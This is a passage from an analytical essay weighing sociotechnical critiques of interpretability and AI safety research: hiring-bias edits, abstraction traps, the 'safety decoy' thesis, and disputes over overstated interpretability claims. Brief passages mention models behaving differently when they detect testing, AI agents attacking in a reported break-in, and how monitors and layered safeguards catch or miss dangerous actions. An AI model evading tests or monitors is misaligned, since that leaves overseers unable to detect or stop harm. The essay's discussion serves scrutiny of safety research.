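Karvonen and Marks count a model as fair if it gives the same answer when only the name on a résumé changes. Other definitions can conflict with this one. Suppose that 40% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants hold an expensive certificate, and that the model recommends everyone who has it and nobody else. Changing a name would never change the answer, but White applicants would be twice as likely to get an interview. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the job requires the certificate and why fewer Black applicants have it, and researchers can't answer either question from the model's activations. Ahsan and Wallace reject equal rates as a general goal in medicine because a patient's race may be associated with relevant clinical facts. Neutralising race also would not have fixed the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues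 studied, because its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

A model can also treat groups equally while judging candidates poorly. A model that rejected everyone would have no racial gap, and Karvonen and Marks had no record of which candidates would have done the job well. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) addresses part of this problem by testing whether models decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. When the candidates' race or gender was apparent, most of the models still picked one in more than 10% of cases.

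The measured size of a bias can depend on the test. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which covers 41,717 comparisons, shows that forcing a model to choose between two résumés can create a large apparent bias from format and position alone. Karvonen and Marks avoided this by asking about one candidate at a time.

People may also disagree about which gaps to remove, and a better edit to the model would not resolve that dispute because it is about justice. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that only one of 14 models favoured candidates with White-sounding names, whereas studies of human employers have often found that preference. Karvonen and Marks treat a preference for Black candidates as a bias to correct, and one of their instructions explicitly forbids it. Someone who expects human interviewers to discriminate against Black candidates later in the process might prefer to leave that preference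 in place.

The edit also doesn't help anyone decide whether a language model should screen applicants at all. Karvonen and Marks assume that companies already use such systems, which is reasonable for an engineering study, but a rejected applicant might still want a person to read her résumé.

An employer would also need to retest the system whenever the model, the job description or the instructions changed, since a paragraph about company culture was enough to bring the bias back. Tripathy and Buckmann found that retraining fewer than 6,000 of Gemma-3 12B's 12 billion weights could make its mortgage decisions discriminatory. The edit does not oblige anyone to run these tests or to compensate the people they show to have been treated unfairly. It also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model would depend on the developer to apply it.

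### Who chose the tasks

Researchers made the main choices in these experiments. Marks and colleagues chose which 55 features to remove from the classifier. They recruited people to rate how understandable the features were from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. Karvonen and Marks took their measure from earlier hiring audits and limited it to two races and two genders. They acknowledge that this leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, among other things. Ahsan and Wallace borrowed tasks from earlier medical AI research and chose conditions that strongly activated the feature they had found. None of the papers describes job applicants or patients helping to choose the task or the measure.

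Consulting job applicants might have changed what the hiring study emphasised. Black applicants would have had good reason to ask why making Mistral fairer had left them 13 points worse off, while White applicants might have welcomed the result. The two groups would probably not have agreed on a single measure, but both would have cared about their actual chances of an interview, which Karvonen and Marks report only in an appendix.

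Researchers who want the field to be more useful have not fully addressed the needs of people affected by models' decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to identify an audience and to compare their methods with prompting and retraining, as AxBench did. Its checklist gives developers, practitioners and policymakers as examples of an audience, but it could reasonably include patients and job applicants too.

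These experiments refute the claim that research on model internals cannot help people whom AI treats unfairly today. The hiring edit reduced bias that careful instructions could not, although the medical results were disappointing. The experiments do much less to address the complaint that affected communities have no say in the research. Researchers mostly chose problems that suited their tools, with two groups to compare and a simple choice for the model to make, and many of the harms that communities describe do not fit this form.

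## Does the research turn safety into a technical puzzle?

A researcher with a good tool tends to look for problems it fits, and may come to describe every problem in the tool's terms. The philosopher Maya Krishnan gave a similar warning in *Against Interpretability* (2020), a critique of interpretability in machine learning generally. Other critics have made similar complaints about AI safety as a whole, and some add that this narrow view of the problems suits AI companies.

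### A solution mistaken for the problem

Krishnan disputes the common belief that machine learning suffers from a "black box problem". In her view, people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination, and understanding the algorithm is one way to get it. Anyone who calls the lack of understanding "the problem" sets aside the other ways without examining them, which "artificially constrains the solution space". She would rather people name their goal and then consider every means of reaching it.

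The hospital software that passed over sicker Black patients fits her argument well, because Obermeyer and colleagues found and reduced its bias without examining its internals. A hospital that had defined its problem as being unable to see inside the software might have spent years tracing computations that were working as intended.

Krishnan also doubts that "interpretability" has a clear meaning. A person might want to understand a prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it, and a causal account of the process does not necessarily give the reasons. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The comparison poses a problem for research on circuits, because an applicant who received a perfectly accurate circuit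 diagram from her bank would know how the model computed her refusal, but not whether the bank had good grounds for it.

Sometimes, though, people do want the causal account. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed to know what led OpenAI's agents to attack, whether or not anything justified it. The availability of other methods also depends on the goal. Someone who wants to prevent discrimination can audit outcomes, change a prediction target or hand the decision back to a person. Someone looking for hidden misalignment has fewer options, because a misaligned model can pass a test if it detects that it is being tested. If Kästner and Crook are right that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, Krishnan's objection is much weaker for safety than for fairness. She doesn't claim that her case for abandoning the concept of interpretability is decisive.

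Part of Krishnan's advice, to start from a concrete goal, has since become respectable within the field. Google DeepMind's "pragmatic interpretability" also starts from one. But the simple methods it recommends trying first are still methods that engineers apply to a model, whereas Krishnan's principle would also allow changing who may use the model, or for what.

### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in more detail how technical researchers lose sight of the setting of their work. They presented the paper at the conference now called FAccT and aimed it at computer scientists trying to build fair algorithms. Such researchers learn early to practise abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that follow from this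 habit. The framing trap and the solutionism trap apply most directly to research on circuits.

Researchers fall into the framing trap when they don't model the whole system over which a social standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. Selbst and colleagues give the example of software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Its developers might guarantee that any racial disparity in its recommendations stays below a certain size, but judges follow such recommendations only some of the time.

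A small calculation shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose that the software recommends detention at the same rate t for two groups, and that judges follow it in a share a of cases. In the rest they detain the groups at their own rates, j₁ and j₂. If judges ignore the software equally often for both groups, the difference in actual detention rates is

[at + (1 − a)j₁] − [at + (1 − a)j₂] = (1 − a)(j₁ − j₂).

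A court can have a disparity even when its software has none. If judges follow the software 60% of the time and their own rates differ by 20 percentage points in the other cases, a gap of 8 points remains.

Mechanistic interpretability corrects only half of the abstraction that Selbst and colleagues criticize. Computer scientists who treat a system as a black box ignore both its internals and the origins of its inputs. Work on circuits examines the internals but still ignores where the inputs come from. A team can therefore understand a model far better than before without learning more about the court, clinic or company that uses it.

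Studying a model in isolation becomes a trap only when somebody draws a conclusion about the wider system. Wang and colleagues avoided it because they claimed only to explain how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. A lab would fall into it by concluding that a model is safe to release because the lab can detect dangerous behaviour inside it. Suppose a detector flags 90% of dangerous actions and staff stop half of those it flags. Together they prevent 45% of dangerous actions. Improving the detector to 99% would raise this to 49.5%, while improving the staff response to 80% instead would raise it to 72%. The response depends on staffing, on who has authority to halt a test, and on whether anyone has switched the detector on. The monitoring system that OpenAI says would have given early warning of the July 2026 break-in was not running at the time.

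People may also respond badly to good information. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recall in *Studying People to Study AI* that explainable AI researchers built their methods on the assumption that transparency would help people work with AI. Experiments with users then found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on AI and make worse decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that research on AI safety and ethics will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

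Selbst and colleagues regard fairness as a property of social and legal systems, such as courts, and think it is a category error to attribute it to software alone. The comparison with safety is limited because some dangers are easier to locate in a model. A tendency to break into other people's computers is dangerous almost anywhere, but answering a question about lethal doses may be dangerous when one person asks and routine when a nurse does. The framing trap is a more serious problem for research on dangers that depend on who is using the model.

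### The solutionism trap

The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. Selbst and colleagues say that researchers who start from a technology and work outwards never get to ask whether to build it. They are most wary of this approach where people disagree about what fairness means, since code fixes one definition in place, and where a social setting is too complicated to model.

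Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit is a good example of the trap, because it presupposes that a model will screen the résumés. Scanning for hidden aims similarly presupposes that somebody will train a model that might have them. Deciding not to train that model, or to wait, would also remove the danger and would require no interpretability tools.

However, the charge of solutionism doesn't fit everyone who works on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has called for a pause in AI development, which is far from a technical fix. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which applies the idea of abstraction traps to several branches of AI research, even describes AI safety as taking a "rather radical approach" to systems-level thinking, citing its work on AI arms races. The charge is more plausible against the labs, which have a commercial reason to assume that they will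 keep building models.

Selbst and colleagues also explain how a technical definition can become the accepted one. They borrow the idea of "closure" from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how societies settle on one version of a technology. Closure comes when the relevant groups consider a problem solved, sometimes because they have redefined it to fit a solution they already have. If computer scientists agree that fairness is a mathematical quantity, they can solve it, but only because they have defined it so narrowly.

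Mechanistic interpretability shows little sign of heading for closure so far. Google DeepMind's team publicly gave up its main programme rather than announcing that it had solved safety. The remedy that Selbst and colleagues propose is also fairly mild. They ask researchers to include at least one social element in the system they study. An interpretability team could do this by testing whether its alerts lead staff to stop an agent in time, as well as whether the alerts are correct.

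### The safety decoy

Two of the five people who wrote about the traps, danah boyd and Janet Vertesi, offered a more drastic diagnosis at FAccT in June 2026, together with Alex Taylor and Benjamin Shestakofsky. Vertesi and colleagues use "Project of AI" to mean the effort by which the people who fund and build AI gather wealth and power. They call any activity that serves this project by misdirection a "decoy". Companies create some decoys deliberately, but well-meaning critics create others while believing they are challenging the industry.

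The paper describes five decoys: safety, regulation, arguments about what AI really is, the belief that it is inevitable, and talk of how it will disrupt jobs. Safety acts as a decoy when people treat it as a matter of technical details and particular uses and leave aside who gains power.

Vertesi and colleagues think the vagueness of the word "safety" is useful to companies, which can use it to distinguish their products for investors and to signal responsibility to critics. Talk of existential risk also lets companies present themselves as best placed to prevent a catastrophe. Public concern then eases, and a market develops for "safe" products. Meanwhile, hardly anyone examines the investment deals, data centres and ownership arrangements that give the companies their power.

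The evidence for this is social theory and examples. Vertesi and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement that it would operate as if the risks were existential. They also mention Anthropic's description of its "portfolio approach" to safety, and both companies' assurances in early 2026 about military uses of their models. These examples show that companies talk a great deal about safety and have something to gain from doing so. They don't show what journalists, legislators or voters would otherwise have focused on, and Vertesi and colleagues don't try to measure that.

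The argument also concerns AI safety in general. Technical research appears in it mainly as something companies sponsor to calm people's worries. Its closest remark to interpretability is that "Transparency into algorithmic tools is not where accountability lies" when a small elite is building lasting power. boyd (2026), in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, wrote more bluntly that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances". Circuits and features are technical details, so the argument easily extends to them, but it extends just as easily to nearly everything else people do to improve AI systems.

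That breadth makes the theory hard to test. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI developers. Most people would take this as a sign that talk of safety can go together with support for regulation, but Vertesi and colleagues consider it another decoy, because established companies can use rules they help to write against newcomers. They may well be right about Altman, who later went along with President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI. But if resisting regulation and requesting it both confirm the theory, its supporters need to say what would count against it.

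The remedies they accept suggest a way to test the decoy theory. They favour stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and the closing of tax loopholes. They also prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how dominant companies deal with others, to its AI Act, which regulates the technology. A researcher could check whether people who hear more about AI safety become less interested in antitrust or taxation. If they clearly do not, that would count against the decoy theory, at least as a claim about the public.

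### Structural harm in "safe" AI

In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, distinguishes several things that governments and companies might mean by safe AI. They might mean that it works as its developers expect, resists attackers, or avoids visibly undesirable behaviour. Deepak P's complaint is that a system could meet all these standards and still do harm that nobody sees.

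Deepak P gives the example of a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that track her race or gender. The software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. She has to prove that it treated her unfairly, but the evidence is inside a system whose decisions aren't explained, so she may not realise that she has grounds to complain. He lists three kinds of transparency that could help: publishing the source code and training data, publishing the system's objectives, and justifying each decision. He finds that people debating AI safety have hardly discussed any of them. Exploitative systems could therefore continue under "a veneer of safety", which is close to a charge of safety washing.

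Deepak P also offers some evidence of an effect on law. In the April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people. In December 2023, after a global AI safety summit in Britain, the European Parliament said in a press release that the law would ensure that "AI in Europe is safe". He infers that concern for people had become secondary. This is weak evidence, because it compares a legal text with a press release, and the sentence in the press release also mentions fundamental rights and democracy.

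His example, however, shows how research on model internals could be useful. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for instance, examining Claude 4 Sonnet's internals might have exposed the bias that its written reasoning left out. Deepak P mostly complains that people in the safety debate ask for too little transparency, so he has less reason than Vertesi and colleagues to object to interpretability.

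### A community with its own habits

Another explanation for the narrowing is sociological. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "AI safety epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its central ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future; and the study of existential risk. The paper examines how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

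They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI and the future. She then takes a job building language models, and turns to the same community's forums for papers on making them safer. The people who taught her what the problem was also advised her on her career and now judge her solutions, though nobody has forced a view of safety on her.

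This resembles Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of the newcomers who brought concern about existential risk into interpretability, so it applies mainly to the field in the narrow cultural sense. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adopts Ahmed and colleagues' worry that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and document their work so that outsiders can challenge it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside academia may have lost some of academia's strengths.

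Some of the more direct evidence about researchers' attitudes comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. The 32 technical researchers surveyed tended to value research with human subjects less than others did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. In the interviews, though, several technical researchers complained about this themselves. One participant described an "obsession with a single metric" and said that scales from 0 to 100 were arbitrary.

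Participants said that a lack of time, money and access to people held them back most. Some of what looks like a narrow idea of safety may therefore reflect limited resources, since running a probe takes much less time and money than studying hospital patients. The sample also came mainly from one conference on safe and ethical AI, whose attendees probably care more than most about working across disciplines, so the gap in attitudes may be wider elsewhere.

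### Where the critics disagree

These critics want different things, and some of their proposals conflict. Sociotechnical critics commonly demand that developers involve the people their systems affect. Vertesi and colleagues include participatory design, which does this, in the inevitability decoy. They say that consulting communities "feeds rather than resists the Project of AI" because it draws more people into building a future that somebody else has already declared inevitable, and leaves decisions about money and ownership unchanged.

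They similarly argue that although biased algorithms do "reprehensible harms", attention to these harms also ends up serving the industry. Their paper addresses the FAccT community, which has spent years measuring bias and proposing ways to reduce it. If they are right, that work is open to the same objection as research on circuits.

A critic therefore can't simply add Vertesi and colleagues' argument to the case for consulting affected communities. Suppose a lab invited tenants to help decide which features of a tenant-screening model its researchers should study. Someone who objects that interpretability leaves out affected people would call this progress, but Vertesi and colleagues would probably see it as a more effective decoy, because the tenants would have helped to build the product.

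The two positions can be partly reconciled if the tenants can make important decisions. Vertesi and colleagues object to participation as a ritual that leaves such decisions unchanged, and Bo and colleagues have a related worry about "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants for show. The first objection is much weaker if the tenants can stop the landlord from using the model. That power also addresses the question of whether to build something at all, which Selbst and colleagues think technical researchers never reach.

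The critics disagree in a similar way about transparency. Deepak P wants much more of it, Krishnan doubts that it is the right goal, and Vertesi and colleagues think it misses the real source of power. Better tools for reading a model's internals would partly satisfy Deepak P but do almost nothing to address Vertesi and colleagues' objection, so a developer who hopes to answer "the sociotechnical critique" has to choose which critic to answer.

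### Does technical work displace institutional remedies?

The critics' most serious claim is that institutions would do more to control AI if technical research did not absorb so much effort and attention. The evidence considered so far is mostly about what researchers study and how they talk, but researchers can have narrow interests without weakening anyone else's efforts at reform.

Much of the critics' own material suggests that the AI safety community supports both technical and institutional measures. Ahmed and colleagues list policy advocacy among the community's activities and find its members in policy organisations as well as in companies and universities. They say the community turns moral convictions into both technical solutions and policy recommendations. *AI Development for the Public Interest* reports "vigorous discussions" of policy and ethics that grew out of AI safety.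 Sharkey and colleagues' review of interpretability also covers policy.

But a community can support both without giving them equal weight, and different people are often involved in each. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, safety papers on interpretability outnumbered those on auditing by nearly 60 to one. Machine learning conferences are a poor place to look for work on institutions, since lawyers and political scientists publish elsewhere. Even so, the count suggests what a young researcher at such a conference would take AI safety to be. Funders presumably affect the balance too.

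The kind of institutional remedy also matters. Safety advocates are best known for proposing a pause, licences for developers or laws on catastrophic risk, which address the danger that models pose. Vertesi and colleagues want measures that address the companies' economic power. Work on safety might strengthen the case for the first set of measures and still draw attention away from antitrust and taxation. This version of the displacement claim is more defensible and fits the evidence that the same people support both research and regulation. It remains a hypothesis, because none of these critics compares what happened with what would have happened without the research.

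The idea of safety doesn't require this split. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, a campaign to break up a frontier lab would count as AI safety if it aimed to make AI less harmful.

### Interpretability as one layer among several

People who value technical work usually reply that nobody expects it to be enough by itself. They see interpretability as one layer of protection alongside others such as tests, monitoring, security and law. In their view, critics who attack it for failing to control corporate power are faulting it for not doing a job it isn't meant to do.

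The mathematics of layered safeguards supports the reply up to a point. If two safeguards fail independently, the probability that both miss a dangerous action is the product of their individual miss rates. Adding an unreliable probe that misses 50% of dangerous actions to a monitor that misses 20% would therefore halve the share missed, from 20% to 10%.

The argument for layered safeguards is weakest where it assumes that they fail independently. If one company runs two safeguards and forgets to switch them on, the second adds nothing. Safeguards outside the company, such as a potential victim's own security or a regulator's inspection, are more likely to fail at different times and for different reasons. The argument for layers is therefore also an argument for building up institutions, especially ones that don't depend on the developer.

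In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part. They think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and that it should become central. In November 2026 they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab.

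One of their reasons, particularly relevant to interpretability, is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society needs protection that doesn't depend on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Even if a frontier lab learns to detect every hidden aim in its own models, this won't protect a hospital from a criminal who runs someone else's model. The hospital needs secure computers, backups and staff who know what to do when the systems go down.

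Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sociotechnical critics that institutions matter more than most technologists admit. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the progress of its capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view of AI as a "normal technology" in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and Vertesi and colleagues cite earlier work by the pair to support the point that superintelligence distracts from real problems. But Kapoor and colleagues also take advanced AI seriously as a transformative technology and want institutions to change so that society can benefit from it. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI, and they want to know whether reforms could speed up drug testing. Vertesi and colleagues would probably regard much of this as help for the Project of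 AI.

The reply from layers can also make it too easy to assume that engineers can look after the model while other people look after society. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, criticises a similar division of labour in debates about whether accuracy conflicts with fairness or interpretability. On the common view, engineers work out what a model must give up, and ethicists or policymakers decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Fazelpour objects that nobody can judge the trade-off from the model alone. Doctors might, for instance, make more accurate decisions with a model they understand than with a slightly more accurate one they misread.

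The same problem arises with a probe for harmful intent. If a regulator sees only the finished probe and its score, someone else has already decided which requests count as harmful.

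## Has the research given the public and lawmakers false reassurance?

A regulator who knows a probe only by its score may also trust it more than it deserves. Some critics think this has already happened on a larger scale. They say publicity about looking inside AI models has persuaded people that somebody understands these models, and has made regulation seem less urgent. This charge is narrower than Vertesi and colleagues' claim that safety in general is a decoy, and it should be easier to check.

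The argument that the research has given false reassurance has three steps. First, researchers or their employers promote results beyond what the experiments show. Audiences then come to believe that developers understand their models, or soon will. Finally, pressure for regulation falls. The second and third steps can each fail even if the one before holds. Readers may not believe a company's exaggerated claims, and those who do may still want regulation because they think a company that can inspect its models should be required to.

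### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper provided the best-known evidence for the first step. On May 5, 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do and gave each a probability. The paper, on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, appeared later that month, and Casper judged that it had done three of them. It showed that many features looked understandable and that changing a feature altered the model's output in a recognisable way. It also identified some features relevant to safety, which he counted as a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. The seven things it did not do included matching other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

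He gave the paper a score of −0.74. For each prediction with probability p, it gained 1 − p points if it did the thing and lost p points if it didn't. The total is therefore the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

−0.74 = 3 − 3.74.

Casper expected the paper to do 3.74 of the ten things, and it did three. The count had to be a whole number, so only four would have been closer to his expectation. The shortfall is small, and the negative score sounds worse than it is. Casper also noted that the paper did everything he had thought more likely than not, and nothing else on the list.

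The paper's omissions matter more than the score. Casper called it "full of brilliant experiments" but thought it continued a habit of presenting hand-picked examples without comparing the method with simpler methods. He objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". A reader could take this to mean that the method makes large models understandable, while a researcher, if challenged, could say it meant only that some of the features make sense. The paper also left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a component seems to represent one concept on one set of texts and a different concept on another.

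Casper also complained about the publicity. Anthropic had not put the work through peer review, which might have toned down the claims. Its staff promoted each new paper with a round of posts announcing a breakthrough, and the company appeared to have arranged for a *New York Times* article to come out alongside this one. He was starting to suspect that safety washing explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

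That suspicion goes further than Casper's evidence. Safety washing is partly about motive, and a team that sincerely hoped to make models safer might have published the same paper, since researchers often show that a method works before they test whether it beats the alternatives. Casper had shown that the publicity claimed more than the results supported, but to show why, he would have needed to know how Anthropic chose its experiments. He made the charge tentatively, and he did not dismiss sparse autoencoders altogether. He cited Marks and colleagues' work, which includes the experiment on professors and nurses, as evidence that sparse autoencoders could help with a task of practical value.

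### The replies

Some readers defended the paper as science. Before it appeared, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model, and outside researchers could not have run that experiment. One reader added that eye-catching results help build enthusiasm for a young field. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress in the following year on testing how robust its approach was.

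Another asked whether the steering demonstrated in the paper already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had steered with whatever features they happened to find. He said a harder test would start from a list of desired changes and see whether the features could produce them. He added that the paper had not compared steering with other ways of changing a model, though he admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because training a sparse autoencoder takes so much computing power in advance.

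Later results partly support both sides. When AxBench made such a comparison in 2025, steering with sparse autoencoder features performed far worse than prompting, so Casper was right to doubt that the method was competitive. But within a year of his post, Anthropic had run the exercise Amodei describes in his essay, in which teams looked for a flaw planted in a model. That was much closer to the kind of test Casper wanted, and it counts against the view that the company cared only about appearances.

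The most direct reply was that Anthropic had stated the limits of its work. Anthropic wrote in the paper that it was "unclear" whether its methods were getting at "the fundamental thing we care about". In the *New York Times* article, Chris Olah said that many challenges remained, although "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The article also included critical comments.

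Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues had been careful to say how much remained to be done. He replied that the public's misconceptions must come from somewhere, and that broad statements in the papers probably contribute to them. I think this is fair up to a point. A caveat deep in a long technical paper reaches far fewer people than the announcement does. Olah's remark shows how little a caveat may change, because he admits to unsolved problems and still leaves the impression that the worst is over.

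### The claim that the black box was "resolved"

Casper's most serious example involved Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In October 2023 Anthropic had reported finding understandable features in a transformer with one layer, while even GPT-2 small has twelve.

The firm then told policymakers, including in written evidence to Britain's House of Lords, that although supporters of AI safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, recent advances had "resolved this issue, thereby ensuring the integrity of open-source code models". Interpretability researchers, some employed by frontier labs, called this claim false in published work.

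They were right, because even in late 2026 Barez and colleagues consider the field's benefits for safety largely untested. The conclusion about open-source models would not follow even if the premise were true, because once a developer has released a model's weights, people can retrain the model to behave differently, whatever anyone has learned about its internals.

Casper thought Anthropic's publicity seemed to have led to the claim. Some of his readers blamed only the firm that made it, and one accused the firm of "making bald faced lies to major governments". The claim's wording refers only to advances "in the AI sector" and names no paper or company, so it doesn't show where the firm got the idea.

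Most of the fault lies with Andreessen Horowitz. No reasonable reading of research on a one-layer model supports the word "resolved", and the firm had a financial interest in persuading governments not to restrict AI. Anyone submitting evidence to a parliament can be expected to check it with somebody in the field. The researchers' publicity probably made the claim easier to believe, which is a lesser fault but one they can address. One of Casper's readers suggested that researchers write with hostile readers in mind, but admitted that this would take effort and might not be worthwhile. The easiest way to do it would be to put the main limitation in the announcement's first paragraph, so that a lobbyist could only leave it out deliberately.

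The same case also shows the field correcting an error. Researchers at frontier labs publicly contradicted an argument against regulation that their employers might have found convenient. But corrections usually reach fewer people than the original claim.

### Older warnings

Scholars raised a similar worry long before sparse autoencoders. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the ideal of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. They argued that people who can see into a system may not understand it, and that those who do understand it may have no power to change it. An organisation can even conceal things by releasing so much information that the important parts are hard to find.

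Ananny and Crawford's argument applies quite well to features. No official could read a list of 30 million labels, even though it looks like a thorough disclosure, and a reader can't easily tell which labels are as misleading as "cryptographic keys" was for GPT-2 small. However, Ananny and Crawford were writing about transparency to outsiders, and most interpretability research is meant mainly for engineers, who can run experiments to check a label.

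*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Stanford researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, also warned that an explanation of a large model is not a sufficient reason to trust it. Both warnings are about what could go wrong, and neither came with a measurement of how many people had been misled. In 2021 there was also far less publicity about language models' internals that could have misled people.

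### "Already clean"

A better test of how such claims spread came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata announced what he called good news in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and helped Olah with the early research on image models at OpenAI. He now thinks that he and many others misread the evidence that made neural networks look hopelessly tangled.

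The most famous evidence was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition. On this theory, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts together, and researchers must untangle them with tools such as sparse autoencoders before they can study the network. Cammarata argues that the later layers of InceptionV1 were messy mainly because of faults in its design, and that weak tools made them look worse. When he trained an improved version of the same size on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

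For language models he is only slightly more cautious. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the increase does not measure how much researchers' understanding has improved.

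He thinks many neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then expanded to others connected to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly and would have much less need for a second network to interpret them.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a note on the 90% figure, he says it depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. He doesn't think a single score is very important and at one point removed it, but early reviewers felt "unanchored" without a number, so he put it back.

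The essay came out on October 15. The next day, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 ran an article with the headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (in part, "AI is not a black box, 99% of neurons are clearly visible"). The closest figure in the essay is for one layer of an image model, so the headline turned a result about that layer into a claim about AI in general.

The objections also spread quickly. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, briefly reports three responses. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings and complained that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda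 found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far.

Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of how many neurons have a recognisable job, while Hilton's 0.01% is a judgement of how much of a model's workings anyone can account for, so the two figures contradict each other less than they seem to. Similarly, someone could know the job title of nearly everyone at a bank and still not know why it refused a particular loan.

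In a technical paper, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others tested how few neurons a model needs at each token. In one Qwen model, they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for that token, and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. In late November, a follow-up experiment in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep if its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

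In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. That sounds like good news for anyone who hopes to read large models. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, because the larger model has so many more of them. If N is the total number of neurons, then

N(large) / N(small) ≈ 20 × 37.9 / 21.5 ≈ 35.

The larger model has 35 times as many neurons, so even a much smaller share of them is a lot to read. A press office could accurately report the result as a falling share or a rising number, whichever it preferred. The experiment measures how many neurons matter, not whether each one is understandable, so it does not refute Cammarata's claim about what neurons do. But it suggests that explaining a whole prediction gets harder as models grow, even if every neuron involved is understandable.

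The episode supports the first step of the false reassurance claim, because Cammarata's title was stronger than his hypothesis, much like the broad statements that Casper criticised in 2024. But his caveats were candid and easy to find, which complicates the case. The evidence for the second step is mixed. Some readers were very enthusiastic, and one called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. However, the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports the objection of a prominent critic, Nanda, that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

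The work attracted attention from executives. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. There is no comparable report of a lawmaker citing the essay or changing a vote because of it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

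Public confidence in AI models also depends on companies' own safety claims, which outsiders can seldom check. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

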